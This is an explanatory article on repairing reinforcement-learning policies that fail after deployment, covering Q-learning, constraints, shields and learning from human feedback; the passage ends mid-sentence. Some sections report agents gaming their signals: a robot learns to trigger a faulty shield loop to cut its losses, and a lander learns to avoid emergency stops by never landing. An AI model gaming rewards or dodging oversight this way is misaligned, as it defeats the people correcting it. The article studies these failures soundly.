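# Repairing a reinforcement-learning policy after it fails in deployment

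## What does it mean to repair a policy that fails after deployment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent learns a policy, which is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, stored as a table or a neural network. Developers usually train a policy in one environment, often a simulation, and then use it in another, called the deployment environment. Policy repair means changing a trained policy after it fails in deployment so that the observed failure no longer occurs, while preserving as much of its other behaviour as possible.

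In a simple case from *Correct Me If I'm Wrong* (van Waveren, Pek and colleagues, 2022), a robot learned to assemble a sandwich in a kitchen stocked with sliced onion, but its owner's kitchen has only whole onions. The robot goes to fetch a slice, finds none, and the task stops. The hardware works and chopping is one of the robot's available actions, but the trained policy never selects it.

### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

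The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, which describes everything that matters for the next decision. This includes where the robot stands, what lies on the counter, and whether the onion is whole or sliced. The agent takes an action $a$, such as turning, fetching or chopping. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. The reward might be 1 for a correct sandwich and slightly below zero for each step along the way. An episode runs from a starting state to an end state, here the delivery of the sandwich.

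What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent mildly prefers to reach the reward sooner. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return in a given environment.

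Many algorithms reach a good policy by way of Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a given policy from then on. Anyone who has the correct Q-values of an optimal policy can read off what to do, since the best action in a state is the one with the highest number. Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. After every step the algorithm corrects one entry in a table:

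$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The update compares the old estimate for this action in this state with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It then moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards that target. If the episode has just ended, the target is just the reward. Suppose $\eta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the table entry for chopping an onion starts at 0. Chopping earns no reward itself but leads to a state whose best action has a value of 1, so the target is 0.9. The entry rises to 0.45 after the first update and to 0.675 after the second. Repeated updates like these give the earlier actions credit for the finished sandwich.

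In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the table version converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. Their proof needs bounded rewards, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and, most importantly, an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Learning agents therefore sometimes act at random, which is known as exploration. Because of the same condition, the guarantee does not cover a state that the agent never visits in training.

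### Why an optimal policy can fail

A policy is optimal only for a particular environment, and it can stop being optimal when that environment changes. The sliced onion is one example. Van Waveren and colleagues add two more: a ketchup bottle that has run empty, and a robot that learned to drive on linoleum and gets stuck on a carpet. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists further problems for physical machines: simulators get friction and mass slightly wrong, joints wear, and sensors respond with different delays. In all these cases, the Q-values learned in training don't match the environment the policy now faces. The Q-value for "fetch a slice", for example, is still high, although the action no longer achieves anything.

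A related problem is that the policy may never have encountered a state in training, such as "no slices on the counter, a whole onion on the shelf." In a table, that state's row still contains its initial values, perhaps all zeros, and the choice among equal entries is arbitrary. A neural network produces distinct values for the state, but it extrapolates them from similar states, where fetching a slice was the right action. The problem is worse if the state description omits whether slices are present. Kitchens with and without slices then give the policy identical inputs, and further training cannot teach it to tell them apart until somebody adds the missing information.

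A policy can also violate requirements that nobody stated. The dissertation *Towards Automatically Correcting Robot Behavior Using Non-Expert Feedback* describes robots that achieve their goal in a way that goes against people's expectations or preferences. A typical case is how close a robot may pass to a person, which Pek (2022), in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, treats as something to settle by asking people. Such failures are hard to detect because the return can be as high as it was in training. Software that monitors only the reward will record a success, so a person has to object to the behavior.

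Behdin and colleagues argue against repair itself because such changes are frequent. In the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", developers freeze the policy at deployment, its performance decays, and a human eventually orders a retraining. They prefer agents that never stop learning, and cite Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which has updated itself from live outcomes since 2021. But they restrict the claim to deployments where a trustworthy reward signal keeps arriving, and concede that a robot vacuum cleaner gets plenty of feedback in the factory and only sporadic feedback in a home. The kitchen robot has the same problem. Without a dependable reward after deployment, a person or an automatic check has to identify what went wrong, and somebody has to turn that finding into a change.

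### Constraints and shields

Often the complaint amounts to a limit: never drive onto the carpet, never use more than so much power. A constraint states such a limit apart from the reward. The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second signal, a cost $c$, and a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

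The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return among all policies whose expected total cost is at most $d$. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever the robot drives onto the carpet and 0 otherwise, with no discounting of costs, and $d = 0.1$. The robot may then enter the carpet once in ten episodes on average. Ten entries in one episode followed by 99 episodes with none also satisfy the constraint. If the carpet is a shortcut, the best policy under the constraint will generally enter it as often as the constraint allows.

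A common training method, the Lagrangian method, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple while the measured cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise. Van Waveren and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning takes technical expertise and often cannot formally ensure that the unwanted behaviour never happens. Setting $d = 0$ rules out the behaviour in the formula, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if all of them are zero. But an ordinary learner finds out about a cost by incurring it, and training pushes the measured cost towards zero without proving that the true cost is zero.

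A shield is a component between the policy and the environment that checks each action and blocks or replaces any that break a rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the field that proves properties of hardware and software. Their shield can sit in front of the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or behind the agent, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. The second arrangement matters for repair because it also works on a policy that has stopped learning.

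Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from the rule, written in a formal language for describing sequences of events, and a coarse model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm treats the agent's task as a game against the environment, which may make any move the model allows, and permits only actions after which the agent can still avoid a violation forever. Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, with an inflow valve that has to stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at up to two litres a second, with no outflow, can add six litres.

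The proof covers every step and also shows that the shield never blocks an action it could safely have allowed. Both results hold only if the model of the environment is right. After a deployment failure, there is some reason to doubt the model, because one written for the training kitchen, where sliced onion is always in stock, can be wrong in the same situation as the policy.

Recent software has made shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates tools that generate the model automatically from small grid worlds and compute the shield once, before training starts. The shield's rules concern probabilities, such as the lowest achievable chance of ending up in lava, and the user sets a threshold. This kind of shield still acts on every step, but it limits the risk of a violation, whereas the water-tank shield forbids violations outright.

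### The options after a failure

Somebody responsible for the failed robot has roughly five courses open, and they can be combined.

- Return to an earlier version. A stored policy replaces the current one, and everything learned since then goes. The older behaviour comes back whole, including any faults it had.
- Add a shield and leave the policy alone. Only the executed actions change, and only where the rule applies. The policy's table or parameters stay as they were, so taking the shield away restores the old behaviour exactly.
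- Fine-tune. Training continues from the current parameters, usually on a small amount of new data that shows the corrected behaviour. The old parameters survive as a starting point, but nothing protects the old behaviour unless the method adds some protection.
- Retrain under a new constraint. The agent goes through further reinforcement learning with a limit that was missing before, which a shield enforces or a penalty prices in. The task and its reward stay, and the agent can look for the best behaviour that the limit still allows.
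- Retrain from scratch. Fresh parameters replace the old ones, and developers can put the failure into the new training environment. They keep only what exists outside the policy, such as the reward, the simulator and recorded data.

Going back to an earlier version would not fix the onion failure, because no earlier version had encountered a kitchen without onion slices. It would be the obvious choice if last week's update had caused the fault, which is one reason Behdin and colleagues advise keeping fallback policies ready. A shield that only blocks "fetch a slice" prevents the failed action, but the sandwich still doesn't get made. A shield that replaces it with "fetch an onion and chop it" gets the sandwich made, but only because someone has supplied the missing skill as well as the prohibition. Van Waveren and colleagues combine two of the options by building the shield from a person's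 answer and then retraining the robot under it.

The distinction between keeping a policy and starting again is also less clear than the list suggests. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026), on robots that practise the hard parts of long manipulation tasks, describes periodically training entirely new networks on old experience. The method discards the old parameters but keeps every successful episode and a random fraction of the failed ones.

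### Three measures of a repair

A repair should eliminate the failure that prompted it. Rerunning only the recorded case is weak evidence that it has, because the policy may now handle that case but not similar ones. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* describes how this can happen. When a robot repeatedly restarts practice from nearly the same scene, its updates can overfit to that scene, leaving a policy that fails under ordinary variation. *F4R* (2026), a method for robots to learn from their own failures, accordingly tests each updated policy on both the previous failures and new configurations.

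Repairing a policy takes people's time, training episodes and computation, and it can cause harm while the policy is learning. These have no common unit, and repair methods reduce some of them by increasing others. A shield, for example, can spare the robot many bad episodes, but someone has to spend hours on the rule and the model.

Prior competence is how well the policy performed before the repair on the situations it already handled. A regression is a situation that the policy handled before the repair but fails after it. If $B$ is the set of test situations handled before the repair and $A$ the set handled after it, the share of prior competence kept is $|A \cap B| / |B|$. Regressions are a common side effect of repair. *AeroRSI* (2026), a paper on drones that follow spoken or written directions, reports that a policy trained only on repairs tends to drift in states that needed no repair,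 because it carries over habits from the repairs, such as frequent turning.

A single average reward can hide this. In the invented figures below, a correct dish earns 1 and anything else earns 0. After the repair, the robot chops whole onions, even when a recipe requires them whole.

| Situation | Share of episodes | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe needs slices, slices available | 50% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
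| Recipe needs slices, only whole onions | 30% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Recipe needs a whole onion | 20% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| All episodes | 100% | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The repair raises the average from 0.67 to 0.81, and a developer who looks only at that number will call it a success, even though the success rate for one dish drops from 95% to 30%. Whether the average improves also depends on the household. Where slices are missing in only 5% of episodes and recipes for whole onions make up 45%, the same repair lowers the average from 0.91 to 0.66.

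The top row's average is 0.96 both before and after the repair, which means four failures in a hundred episodes each time. The four failures after the repair need not be the same four as before, so the unchanged average could hide up to four regressions. To find them, a tester has to run both policies from the same starting situations and compare the results pair by pair. Behdin and colleagues also object to using average reward over a long deployment, because when some failures are irreversible, the long-run average can depend on where the agent started and may obscure real differences between agents.

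## How does a person's correction become a constraint for retraining?

Anyone watching a household robot can recognize many of its failures, even if they have never programmed. Van Waveren and colleagues built their repair method on that observation, so people without technical training supply the rule the shield is based on. Earlier work used shields mostly to keep agents safe, and the researchers claim to be the first to use them to repair failed policies.

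### From a failure to a question

The method corrects high-level actions, such as "fetch the tomato slice" or "turn clockwise", and does not change motor control. A deterministic transition function $\delta(s,a)$ gives the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The researchers assume that the robot completes every feasible high-level action and knows about every object in the room. A repair has five steps.

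1. The robot detects that it has entered a failure state $s_F$.
2. It puts together a query from the failure state, the list of actions up to the one that failed, and a function $T$ that turns both into a form people can read. In the onion example, people see a two-dimensional picture of the kitchen, a list of four fetching actions that ends with the chopped onions, and a message asking how the robot could avoid the failure in future.
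3. People reply with a rule, for instance that the robot should fetch an onion and chop it if there is no chopped onion.
4. The rule becomes a shield, which joins any shields from earlier failures.
5. The robot retrains. At each step it chooses among the actions that the shields permit, and a shield replaces the chosen action if a rule requires it. The robot carries out the result, and a Q-learning update follows. This continues until learning converges.

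The researchers leave the design of $T$ to other studies, but the quality of the answers depends on it. Van Waveren (2022), in *Leveraging Non-Experts and Formal Methods to Automatically Correct Robot Failures*, explains that a robot may detect a failure without knowing its cause, so people have to work out the cause from the query. To suggest chopping a tomato, a person needs to know that the robot can chop and that a whole tomato is available. In a pilot study with 18 people, a still picture did not make it clear that the robot was stuck on a carpet, so the researchers added an animation.

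The replies must also be in a form that a program can enforce. The researchers asked people to phrase rules with words such as "always", "never" and "if", which correspond to operators in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

### Three kinds of shield

Action refinement replaces an action that would fail with one or more actions that a person suggested. Let $S_{\text{desired}}$ be the set of all states except the failure states, and let $c(s,a)$ be the suggested replacement. The shield is

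$$\text{refine}_s(a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(s,a) \in S_{\text{desired}} \\ c(s,a) & \text{if } \delta(s,a) \notin S_{\text{desired}} \end{cases}$$

The instruction "fetch a tomato slice" stays unchanged if the kitchen has tomato slices. Otherwise, the robot fetches a whole tomato and chops it.

An alternative-item shield keeps the action and changes the object. With $a\langle p\rangle$ for action $a$ performed on object $p$, $p_o$ for the original object and $p_a$ for the alternative,

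$$\text{alt}(a\langle p_o\rangle) = \begin{cases} a\langle p_o\rangle & \text{if } p_o \text{ is in the environment} \\ a\langle p_a\rangle & \text{if } p_o \text{ is not in the environment} \end{cases}$$

The robot reaches for mayonnaise, for example, when there is no ketchup.

A forbidden-action shield removes every action that leads to an undesired state, and the robot chooses from what remains:

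$$A_{\text{allowed}}(s) = \{a \in A \mid \delta(s,a) \in S_{\text{desired}}\}$$

This is the shield for the carpet. It is placed before the agent, an arrangement that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) calls pre-shielding. Action-refinement and alternative-item shields are placed after the agent, which is post-shielding.

These shields check only one step ahead, whereas the water-tank shield in the previous section accounts for all future steps. A one-step check would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because the tank could overflow only later, while the valve has to stay open. This problem doesn't arise on a floor where the robot can always step back the way it came. The one-step check also takes less computation, because the program evaluates only the states that the robot visits.

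The dissertation that followed in December 2022, *Towards Automatically Correcting Robot Behavior Using Non-Expert Feedback*, considers a wider range of rules. It distinguishes what a robot should do (its goals and constraints) from how it should do it (people's preferences). Some of its examples fit the three shields well. "Never put the mug too close to the edge of the table" forbids an action, and "open the cabinet door before putting something inside" refines one. A preference for having the mug on the left of one's chair is harder to handle, because putting it on the right causes no failure and so the robot never sends a query. Somebody also has to define "too close" as a number. *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2021) estimates such numbers from people's reactions to example runs.

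### Retraining in three kitchens

Van Waveren and colleagues tested the shields in a modified version of Overcooked-AI, a simulated two-dimensional kitchen. For the salad and the cake, the robot stands in the centre of a 3×3 grid and turns to face the items around it. For the coffee, it moves around a 4×5 grid. The robot learns by tabular Q-learning with an exploration rate of 0.1, so it acts at random 10% of the time. Every step earns a reward of −0.04, which favours short solutions. When a refinement replaces one action with a sequence, the whole sequence counts as one step.

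The agent receives a reward of 1 for delivering a correct salad or coffee. It receives 10 for a correct cake, plus 1 for baking the right ingredients. It loses 1 for delivering the wrong salad or cake.

| Task | Change in the new kitchen | What the shield does | Retraining with the shield | Retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | No tomato slices, only whole tomatoes | Fetches a tomato and chops it | Converges about 30% faster on average | Learns, but more slowly and with more negative rewards |
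| Cake | No wheat flour | Fetches almond flour | Converges after 104 episodes on average | No reliable learning, even in 500 episodes |
| Coffee | A carpet on which the robot gets stuck | Removes moves onto the carpet | Converges after 24 episodes on average | No learning, only negative rewards |

In the coffee task, the researchers also trained a robot without the shield, giving it an extra penalty of 1 for stepping onto the carpet. It learned the task but needed 25% more episodes than the shielded robot.

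Most of these comparisons favour the shield, because only the shielded robot benefits from the person's answer. The unshielded robot has to discover by trial and error that almond flour will do, and its low exploration rate gives it few chances. The researchers chose that rate because they wanted a repair without extensive retraining, and they report no runs with more exploration. The penalty version of the coffee task is a fairer comparison, because its reward also penalises stepping on the carpet. There the gap shrinks to about six episodes, 24 against roughly 30. The penalised robot's learning curve was less stable, which the researchers take as a sign of more undesirable actions during training. It has to step onto the carpet to incur the penalty, whereas the shielded robot never does.

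### Does retraining start from the old Q-table?

The paper describes retraining the policy but does not specify whether the robot keeps its old Q-values or starts a new table. The pseudocode lists the old policy among its inputs, but no later line refers to it. The researchers have released their code, which should show whether the old values are kept.

The robot could have started with a new table or kept its old one; the results are compatible with both. In the cake task, the old policy would try to fetch wheat flour, the shield would supply almond flour, and the remaining actions would be unchanged. A robot with its old table might be expected to succeed almost at once, so the 104 episodes it took to converge suggest a new table. But the state description includes the location of each ingredient, so the robot may never have reached the state "almond flour on the counter" in its original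 training. The old table would then have no useful values for that state, and the robot would have to learn the rest of the recipe again.

How a person's correction becomes a constraint determines whether the method repairs the existing policy or retrains from scratch with a shield. Retraining from scratch would discard whatever the robot had learned about other situations.

### The carpet in numbers

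This example, with invented figures, shows how a robot can keep driving onto a carpet that always traps it. Retraining starts from the old table, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, and an episode ends as soon as the robot gets stuck. The robot is carrying the coffee and stands on a tile to the left of the carpet. In the old kitchen, moving right began a three-step route to the delivery point, so its Q-value is $1 - 3 \times 0.04 = 0.88$. Moving down begins a five-step detour with a true value of 0.80. But the robot rarely took the detour in training, so the entry for moving down is still −0.10, left over from a few early attempts that did not reach the delivery point.

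When the robot moves right and gets stuck, it receives only the usual −0.04. The update moves the entry halfway from 0.88 to −0.04, which gives 0.42. The table shows what happens if the robot keeps getting stuck.

| Times stuck | Q-value of right, no penalty | Q-value of right, penalty of 1 | Q-value of down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.56 | −0.10 |
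| 5 | −0.01 | (robot now goes down) | −0.10 |
| Many | −0.04 | (robot now goes down) | −0.10 |

Without a penalty, the value of moving right falls towards −0.04 and stays there, because the robot loses only 0.04 by getting stuck. Since −0.04 is still higher than −0.10, the robot keeps choosing the carpet. This agrees with van Waveren and colleagues' explanation of their own result, that the stuck robot loses only the ordinary step cost.

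Random exploration is unlikely to lead the robot to the detour if the table favours the wrong move on three tiles in a row, because the robot then needs three correct random moves. With exploration at 0.1 and four directions, each has a probability of 0.025, and all three have a probability of 1 in 64,000. A penalty of 1 solves the problem after two failures, because it lowers the value of moving right below that of moving down.

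The shield solves this problem before the first failure by blocking the move right, so the robot takes the best remaining move. If that move is down, the robot starts to learn the detour's value, and the entry for down rises towards 0.80 over repeated deliveries.

A shield helps most where the Q-table contains little reliable information about the alternatives. In the example, if the entry for moving down had been accurate from the start, a single failure would have changed the robot's choice even without a penalty, since 0.42 is less than 0.80.

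Under the shield, the robot never moves right on that tile again, so it never corrects the old value of 0.88 for that action. If somebody switches the shield off after retraining, the robot will drive straight onto the carpet. The old value can also distort the rest of the table. If the program includes forbidden actions when it looks for the highest value in the next state, every route leading to this tile seems better than it is. The maximum should cover only the allowed actions. The pseudocode passes the state, action, reward and next state to the update but does not specify which actions the maximum covers.

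Replaced actions cause a similar difficulty, because either the chosen action or the executed one could get the credit. Suppose the robot chooses "fetch a tomato slice" and the shield makes it fetch and chop a tomato instead. In the pseudocode, the executed action overwrites the chosen one before the update, so the executed action would get the credit. But a Q-table has no separate entry for a sequence of two actions, and in the experiments with wrong rules, the robot learned to trigger the shield, which it could do only if the chosen action received credit.

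Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options for an action that the shield rejects. The action can receive the same reward as its replacement, which gives the agent no reason to stop choosing it. Or it can receive a punishment, which discourages the agent but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids the action. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. According to *RECREG* (2026), which trains a separate backup policy to take over when the shield intervenes, prior work leaves out how the value update treats corrected actions.

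### Can people without training supply the rule?

To find out whether ordinary people can write such rules, van Waveren and colleagues recruited 28 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants averaged 1.89 on a scale of programming experience where 1 means none and 2 means beginner. Each participant saw all three failures and, for each one, explained in their own words why the robot had failed and gave a general rule to prevent it. Two of the researchers graded the answers and agreed on 94% of the explanations and 98% of the rules.

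| Task | Understood the failure | Gave a rule that repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | 82% | 61% |

Seventeen people understood all three failures, and two understood none. The gap between understanding and repair was largest in the coffee task, where about a fifth of the participants identified the carpet as the problem but didn't give a working rule. In their discussion, the researchers report an average repair rate of 67%, but their own task figures average 64%.

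Participants also tried to build each rule from visual programming blocks. In an earlier online study with 279 people, *Exploring Non-Expert Robot Programming Through Crowdsourcing* (2021), van Waveren, Carter and colleagues found that non-experts could write simple robot programs with such blocks after minimal instruction. Van Waveren adds that the work became more taxing when a task required more advanced blocks. In the repair study, even participants whose written answers were correct had trouble with the blocks, and the researchers concluded that natural language is more intuitive.

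Written answers have to be sorted before a robot can use them. The researchers counted the words in each answer and used a clustering algorithm to group answers with similar word counts. This placed 70 of the 84 answers (83%) correctly. The correct groups contained 52 of the 55 correct answers, but also 11 of the 29 wrong ones. A robot that picked an answer at random from the correct groups would therefore get a good rule 83% of the time (52 out of 63), compared with 65% if it picked from all answers.

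Word counts also ignore word order, so this method would treat "use almond flour instead of wheat flour" and "use wheat flour instead of almond flour" as the same answer. The clustering only produces groups, so somebody still has to decide which ones contain the correct rules.

The researchers suggest majority voting as another way to select good feedback. Suppose five people judge independently and each is right with probability 0.61, as in the cake and coffee tasks. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

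$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.61^k \, 0.39^{5-k} \approx 0.70$$

Five voters raise the success rate from 61% to only 70%. Starting from the salad task's 71%, they would raise it to 85%. Reaching 90% in the harder tasks would take more than thirty voters.

This calculation treats all wrong answers as votes for the same alternative. But people can be wrong in different ways, so the most common answer can win without a majority. If no two wrong answers were alike, two matching correct answers out of five would be enough, and the success rate would be about 92%. However, people sometimes make the same mistake, which makes voting less reliable than the formula predicts. In the coffee task, the two groups of incorrect answers came from participants who had copied parts of the instructions.

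Voting also makes the repair more expensive. Participants received $7 and took 28 minutes on average for all three tasks, including the introduction and the programming blocks. At that rate, five answers to one failure would cost about $12 and take up to 47 minutes of people's time. In the coffee task, the shield saved about six simulated episodes compared with the penalty, which would hardly justify the expense. The same saving might justify it on a physical robot, where episodes take longer and can cause damage.

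### What happens when the rule is wrong

For each task, the researchers built one shield from the only wrong answer that consisted of actions the robot could perform.

That detail suggests a simple filter that rejects every answer containing an action the robot does not have. Only three of the 29 wrong answers would remain. If all 55 correct answers passed, 95% of the accepted answers would be correct, which is much better than clustering or a vote of five. Some correct answers would fail as written, however, because they said things like "use an alternative flour" without naming one. The researchers propose such a filter but note that an unavailable action may be a sensible one that the robot ought to have.

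The wrong salad rule was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There are no tomato slices, so the second action fails and triggers the shield, which applies the same rule again, and the robot loops without end. The wrong cake rule caused the same kind of loop because it ended with fetching the missing wheat flour. These loops are possible because the refinement formula checks whether the original action leads to a desired state but does not check the replacement.

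In the salad task, the robot learned to enter the loop. The loop counted as a single step and ended the episode, so the robot lost only 0.04. Delivering a correct salad after ten steps would have earned about 0.6, but the robot kept losing points while exploring for it and converged on the small, certain loss. The researchers could prevent this by adding a large negative reward for triggering the correction. They describe this as expert knowledge, which their method is meant to do without.

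A shield can prevent progress even when its rule is right. A fixed policy can keep proposing actions that the shield corrects, until the task stalls. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls this "shield collapse". Its remedy is to record the corrections a shield would have made, without carrying them out, and train the policy on them. Retraining under the shield also lets the policy change, but it can change for the worse, as in the salad loop.

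The wrong coffee rule had a different defect. It sent the robot one tile down, one right and one up whenever it was about to step onto the carpet. The last move led onto the carpet again, so the shield repeated the sequence, and the robot happened to end up at the delivery point. This version converged fastest of all those the researchers tested and earned a higher reward than the correct shield. Part of its advantage comes from the scoring, which counted the whole detour as one step.

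The rule works only in that kitchen. The researchers point out that in a larger one it might take the robot further from its goal, whereas "never move onto a carpet" applies to any layout. They suspect that people who see a single failure tend to write rules for only that case. Pek gives the same warning in his lecture slides.

The researchers suggest several safeguards besides voting and the filter for unavailable actions:

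- Other people judge whether a correction makes sense before the robot receives it.
- The robot counts consecutive corrections, since a long run of them indicates a loop.
- A benchmark suite tests the shield in a range of scenarios.

Counting corrections would quickly catch the salad and cake loops, but it might miss the coffee rule, which triggered only two corrections in a row. A check on the reward would also miss that rule, because it scored best. Of the proposed safeguards, the benchmark suite is the most likely to expose the coffee rule, but it requires building the other kitchens first, and the researchers do not report having done so.

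### Assumptions behind the results

The experiments depend on conditions that a real household might not provide: the grids are small, the actions always work, and each new kitchen differs from the old one in a single respect. The researchers also built the shields themselves. Van Waveren describes robots that synthesise shields automatically, but the main study treats processing people's answers automatically as a future possibility. A real robot would also need an equivalent of $\delta$. It would have to recognise a carpet before driving onto it, and predict that it would get stuck.

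Repair also assumes that the failure is detected. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a monitor that checks at every step whether the environment still satisfies the assumptions behind a shield. When an assumption is violated, the system repairs the specification and builds a new shield. But an engineer or other expert writes the initial assumptions, so such a monitor would detect the missing tomato slices only if someone had specified that slices would always be available.

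In 2022, van Waveren planned a test on a physical robot as the next step. A robot arm would set a dinner table, following the rule that the fork goes to the left of the plate. The researchers would block that space with another object, and people online would amend the rule, for example to allow the fork on the right.

Van Waveren and colleagues also report no test of the retrained robot in its original kitchen, so their results do not show how much of its earlier competence survived. The shields should do little harm there. If the kitchen has tomato slices and wheat flour, they make no replacements, and if it has no carpet, they allow every move. The robot's performance there would therefore depend mainly on its Q-table.

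In the coffee task, the state includes the positions of the robot and the coffee but not the carpet, so the robot uses the same table entries in both kitchens. In the invented example, a robot that kept its old table and retrained under the shield still has the value 0.88 for moving right, so it would take the short route again if it returned to the old kitchen. A robot that learned from the penalty has −0.56 for that move and would take the longer route there, even though the old kitchen has no carpet. A robot that started with a new table under the shield would also take the longer route, because the shield never let it learn the value of moving right. Both would still deliver the coffee, but two steps later than before, and a test that recorded only successful deliveries would show no difference.

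## How can a constraint be learned when nobody can state the rule?

Van Waveren and colleagues' method depends on people who can state the missing rule, but often nobody can. For example, someone may find a robot's driving alarming without knowing what speed or distance would be acceptable. That person can still rate the robot's behaviour, press a stop button, sort good runs from bad ones or demonstrate the task. An algorithm then has to infer the constraint, and it has to assume more when the person provides less information.

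### Ratings

The easiest case is when the form of the rule is known but the value of a parameter is not. In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an engineer supplies the form of the rule and people's ratings set its one parameter, $\theta$. An inner loop trains a policy under a shield with the current $\theta$. An outer loop collects people's ratings of example runs of that policy and uses them to adjust $\theta$. In the paper's two examples, $\theta$ caps the main engine's thrust on a simulated lunar lander and sets the minimum distance a mobile robot keeps from people.

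The ratings run from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe". The program turns each one into a number. "Fine" stands for the current guess, and each step away from "fine" shifts the number by a fixed amount. The program fits a normal distribution to the results, draws $n$ samples from it, and uses them to update a second normal distribution, which describes its belief about $\theta$. If that belief has mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, and the samples have mean $\bar{x}$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the new values are

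$$\hat{\sigma}_\theta^2 = \frac{1}{\frac{n}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_\theta^2}}, \qquad \hat{\mu}_\theta = \hat{\sigma}_\theta^2 \left( \frac{\mu_\theta}{\sigma_\theta^2} + \frac{n\bar{x}}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

Suppose the old mean is 0.5, ten samples average 0.8, and all variances are 0.04. The old mean gets a weight of 1/0.04 = 25 and the ten samples together get 10/0.04 = 250, so the new mean is (25 × 0.5 + 250 × 0.8) / 275, or about 0.77. The variance drops from 0.04 to about 0.0036. The two loops repeat until an update barely changes the distribution.

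In this formula, $n$ counts the samples the program draws, not the people who gave ratings. If the program drew a hundred samples from a distribution fitted to three people's ratings, it would assign very high confidence to its answer without ratings from anyone else. The method sets a minimum for the variance of the ratings, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

Pek's lunar-lander results come from simulated raters that treated main-engine use above 85% as unsafe. The parameter converged to the right value even with 50% randomness in the feedback, although it needed more episodes. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if all the raters were slightly too cautious, more ratings would only reduce the program's uncertainty around the wrong limit. The researchers also ran two user studies on the mobile robot and report that people perceived the policies as safe, which doesn't show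 whether the policies would prevent collisions.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learns the constraint from feedback, so an engineer doesn't have to supply the form of the rule. Between training rounds, an evaluator labels the agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe, and a classifier uses the labels to learn a cost of 0 or 1 for each state. A label on a long stretch of behaviour doesn't identify the moment that was unsafe, so the method treats the labels of individual states as noisy. If a robot drives down a hallway and onto a forbidden carpet, the hallway tiles are at first labelled unsafe too. Other runs use the hallway without touching the carpet, and their "safe" labels eventually lead the classifier to treat the hallway as safe. A doormat that the robot crosses only on its way to the carpet would get only "unsafe" labels, so the classifier could keep treating it as unsafe.

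### Emergency stops

A supervisor with a stop button can signal that something should not continue, but not what should happen instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a lunar lander whose supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid these stops by landing gently or by never going near the ground. When the researchers trained the lander with RLIF, an earlier method that learns only from the stop signal, it learned to stay in the air, so it no longer descended too fast but lost the ability to land.

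The researchers analyse this through the share of time $d(s,a)$ that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor stops that action, the policy's stop rate is

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The achievable values of $d$ form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Because the stop rate is a weighted sum, the policies that minimise it make up one face of this solid, anything from a single corner to a large flat side. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the face is a single point and avoiding stops is enough to learn the task. If the supervisor stops only one action in one state, the face contains many policies, most of which may be useless. Avoiding stops is then necessary for a good policy, provided the supervisor would never stop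 one, but far from sufficient.

Something else has to choose among the policies on the face, and Pronovost and colleagues use the policy the agent had before the repair. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximises

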